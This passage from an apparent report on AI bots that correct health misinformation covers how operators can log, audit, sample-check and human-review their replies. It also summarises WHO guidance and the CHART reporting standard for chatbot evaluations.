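A trial tests one version of a system, so the operator should repeat the claim checks after every change to the model, its instructions or its documents. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of answers about vitamin D deficiency in children, warns that the model behind a chatbot can change while the chatbot's name stays the same.

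The operator should save each post and reply, along with the model version, the retrieved passages and their dates. If an agency later changes a page, the operator can find every reply that relied on it. Readers often don't notice errors, so complaints will reveal only some of them, and reviewers also need to check a random sample of replies.

If reviewers check 300 replies a week from a bot with a 2% error rate, they will find about six errors in a typical week, and 12 or more in only about one week in fifty. A count of 12 is therefore a good reason to pause the bot and look for a cause.

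Deleting a wrong reply protects new readers but leaves earlier ones misinformed. For a minor error, the operator can leave the reply up, mark the mistake and add the right information. For a dangerous one, such as a wrong dose, the operator should replace the text at once with a notice that explains what was wrong. In either case, the operator should also contact the people in the exchange.

If people can't review every reply, they should review those about doses, age limits, pregnancy, weakened immune systems and new rumours before the bot posts them. A reviewer who reads a fluent draft first may simply accept it. One remedy is to have people reach their own judgment before they see the AI's, as Warren and colleagues describe in *Show me the evidence*. For example, a reviewer could look up the vaccine schedule before opening the draft.

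A public bot should post nothing when it can't find a good source, when the post is true or a joke, or when it has already replied to the same person in that thread. Repeating a correction to someone who has rejected it is likely to annoy them more than inform them. In a private chat, where silence would be confusing, the bot should say what it can't answer and suggest whom to ask. It should do the same when the answer depends on someone's medical history.

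### What official guidance requires

The World Health Organization's guidance deals more with responsibility and oversight than with testing messages on readers. On its AI portal, WHO (2026) allows virtual assistants such as its own S.A.R.A.H. to give health information to the public, but it does not allow AI to give medical advice without proper verification by health professionals. A correction can easily become advice. For example, "The flu shot is safe in pregnancy" is information, but it is close to advice when it answers a pregnant woman who asks whether to have the shot.

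WHO's European office and the University of Zurich asked 54 experts from 27 countries about using AI to communicate in health emergencies. ReliefWeb's *Responsible AI use can advance risk communication and infodemic management in emergencies* summarises their recommendations, which include clear governance, training for health professionals and international coordination. A WHO adviser adds that innovation "should never come at the cost of trust or safety". The summary includes no method for measuring trust and no standard for how hostile or certain a message may sound.

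WHO warned that adopting untested language models too quickly could harm patients and "erode trust in AI", according to a statement quoted by Prensa Latina. Trust in AI is different from trust in a health agency. Gavi reported that when WHO issued guidance on generative AI in January 2024, WHO's chief scientist said the technology could improve health care only if developers, regulators and users accounted for the risks. In September 2026, WHO (2026) published recommendations on the ethical review of health research involving AI. An ethics committee would need to examine a trial that shows people deliberately hostile or overconfident replies.

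The CHART statement sets out what researchers should report when they evaluate a chatbot's health advice. According to the vitamin D study, it emphasises the exact model, the prompts, the standard for judging answers, saved copies of the answers and any answers that could do harm. These details let others repeat a test and find dangerous errors, but they don't include readers' intentions or trust. A health agency that commissions a correction bot can use the contract to require measurement of both and to set the largest fall it will accept in each.
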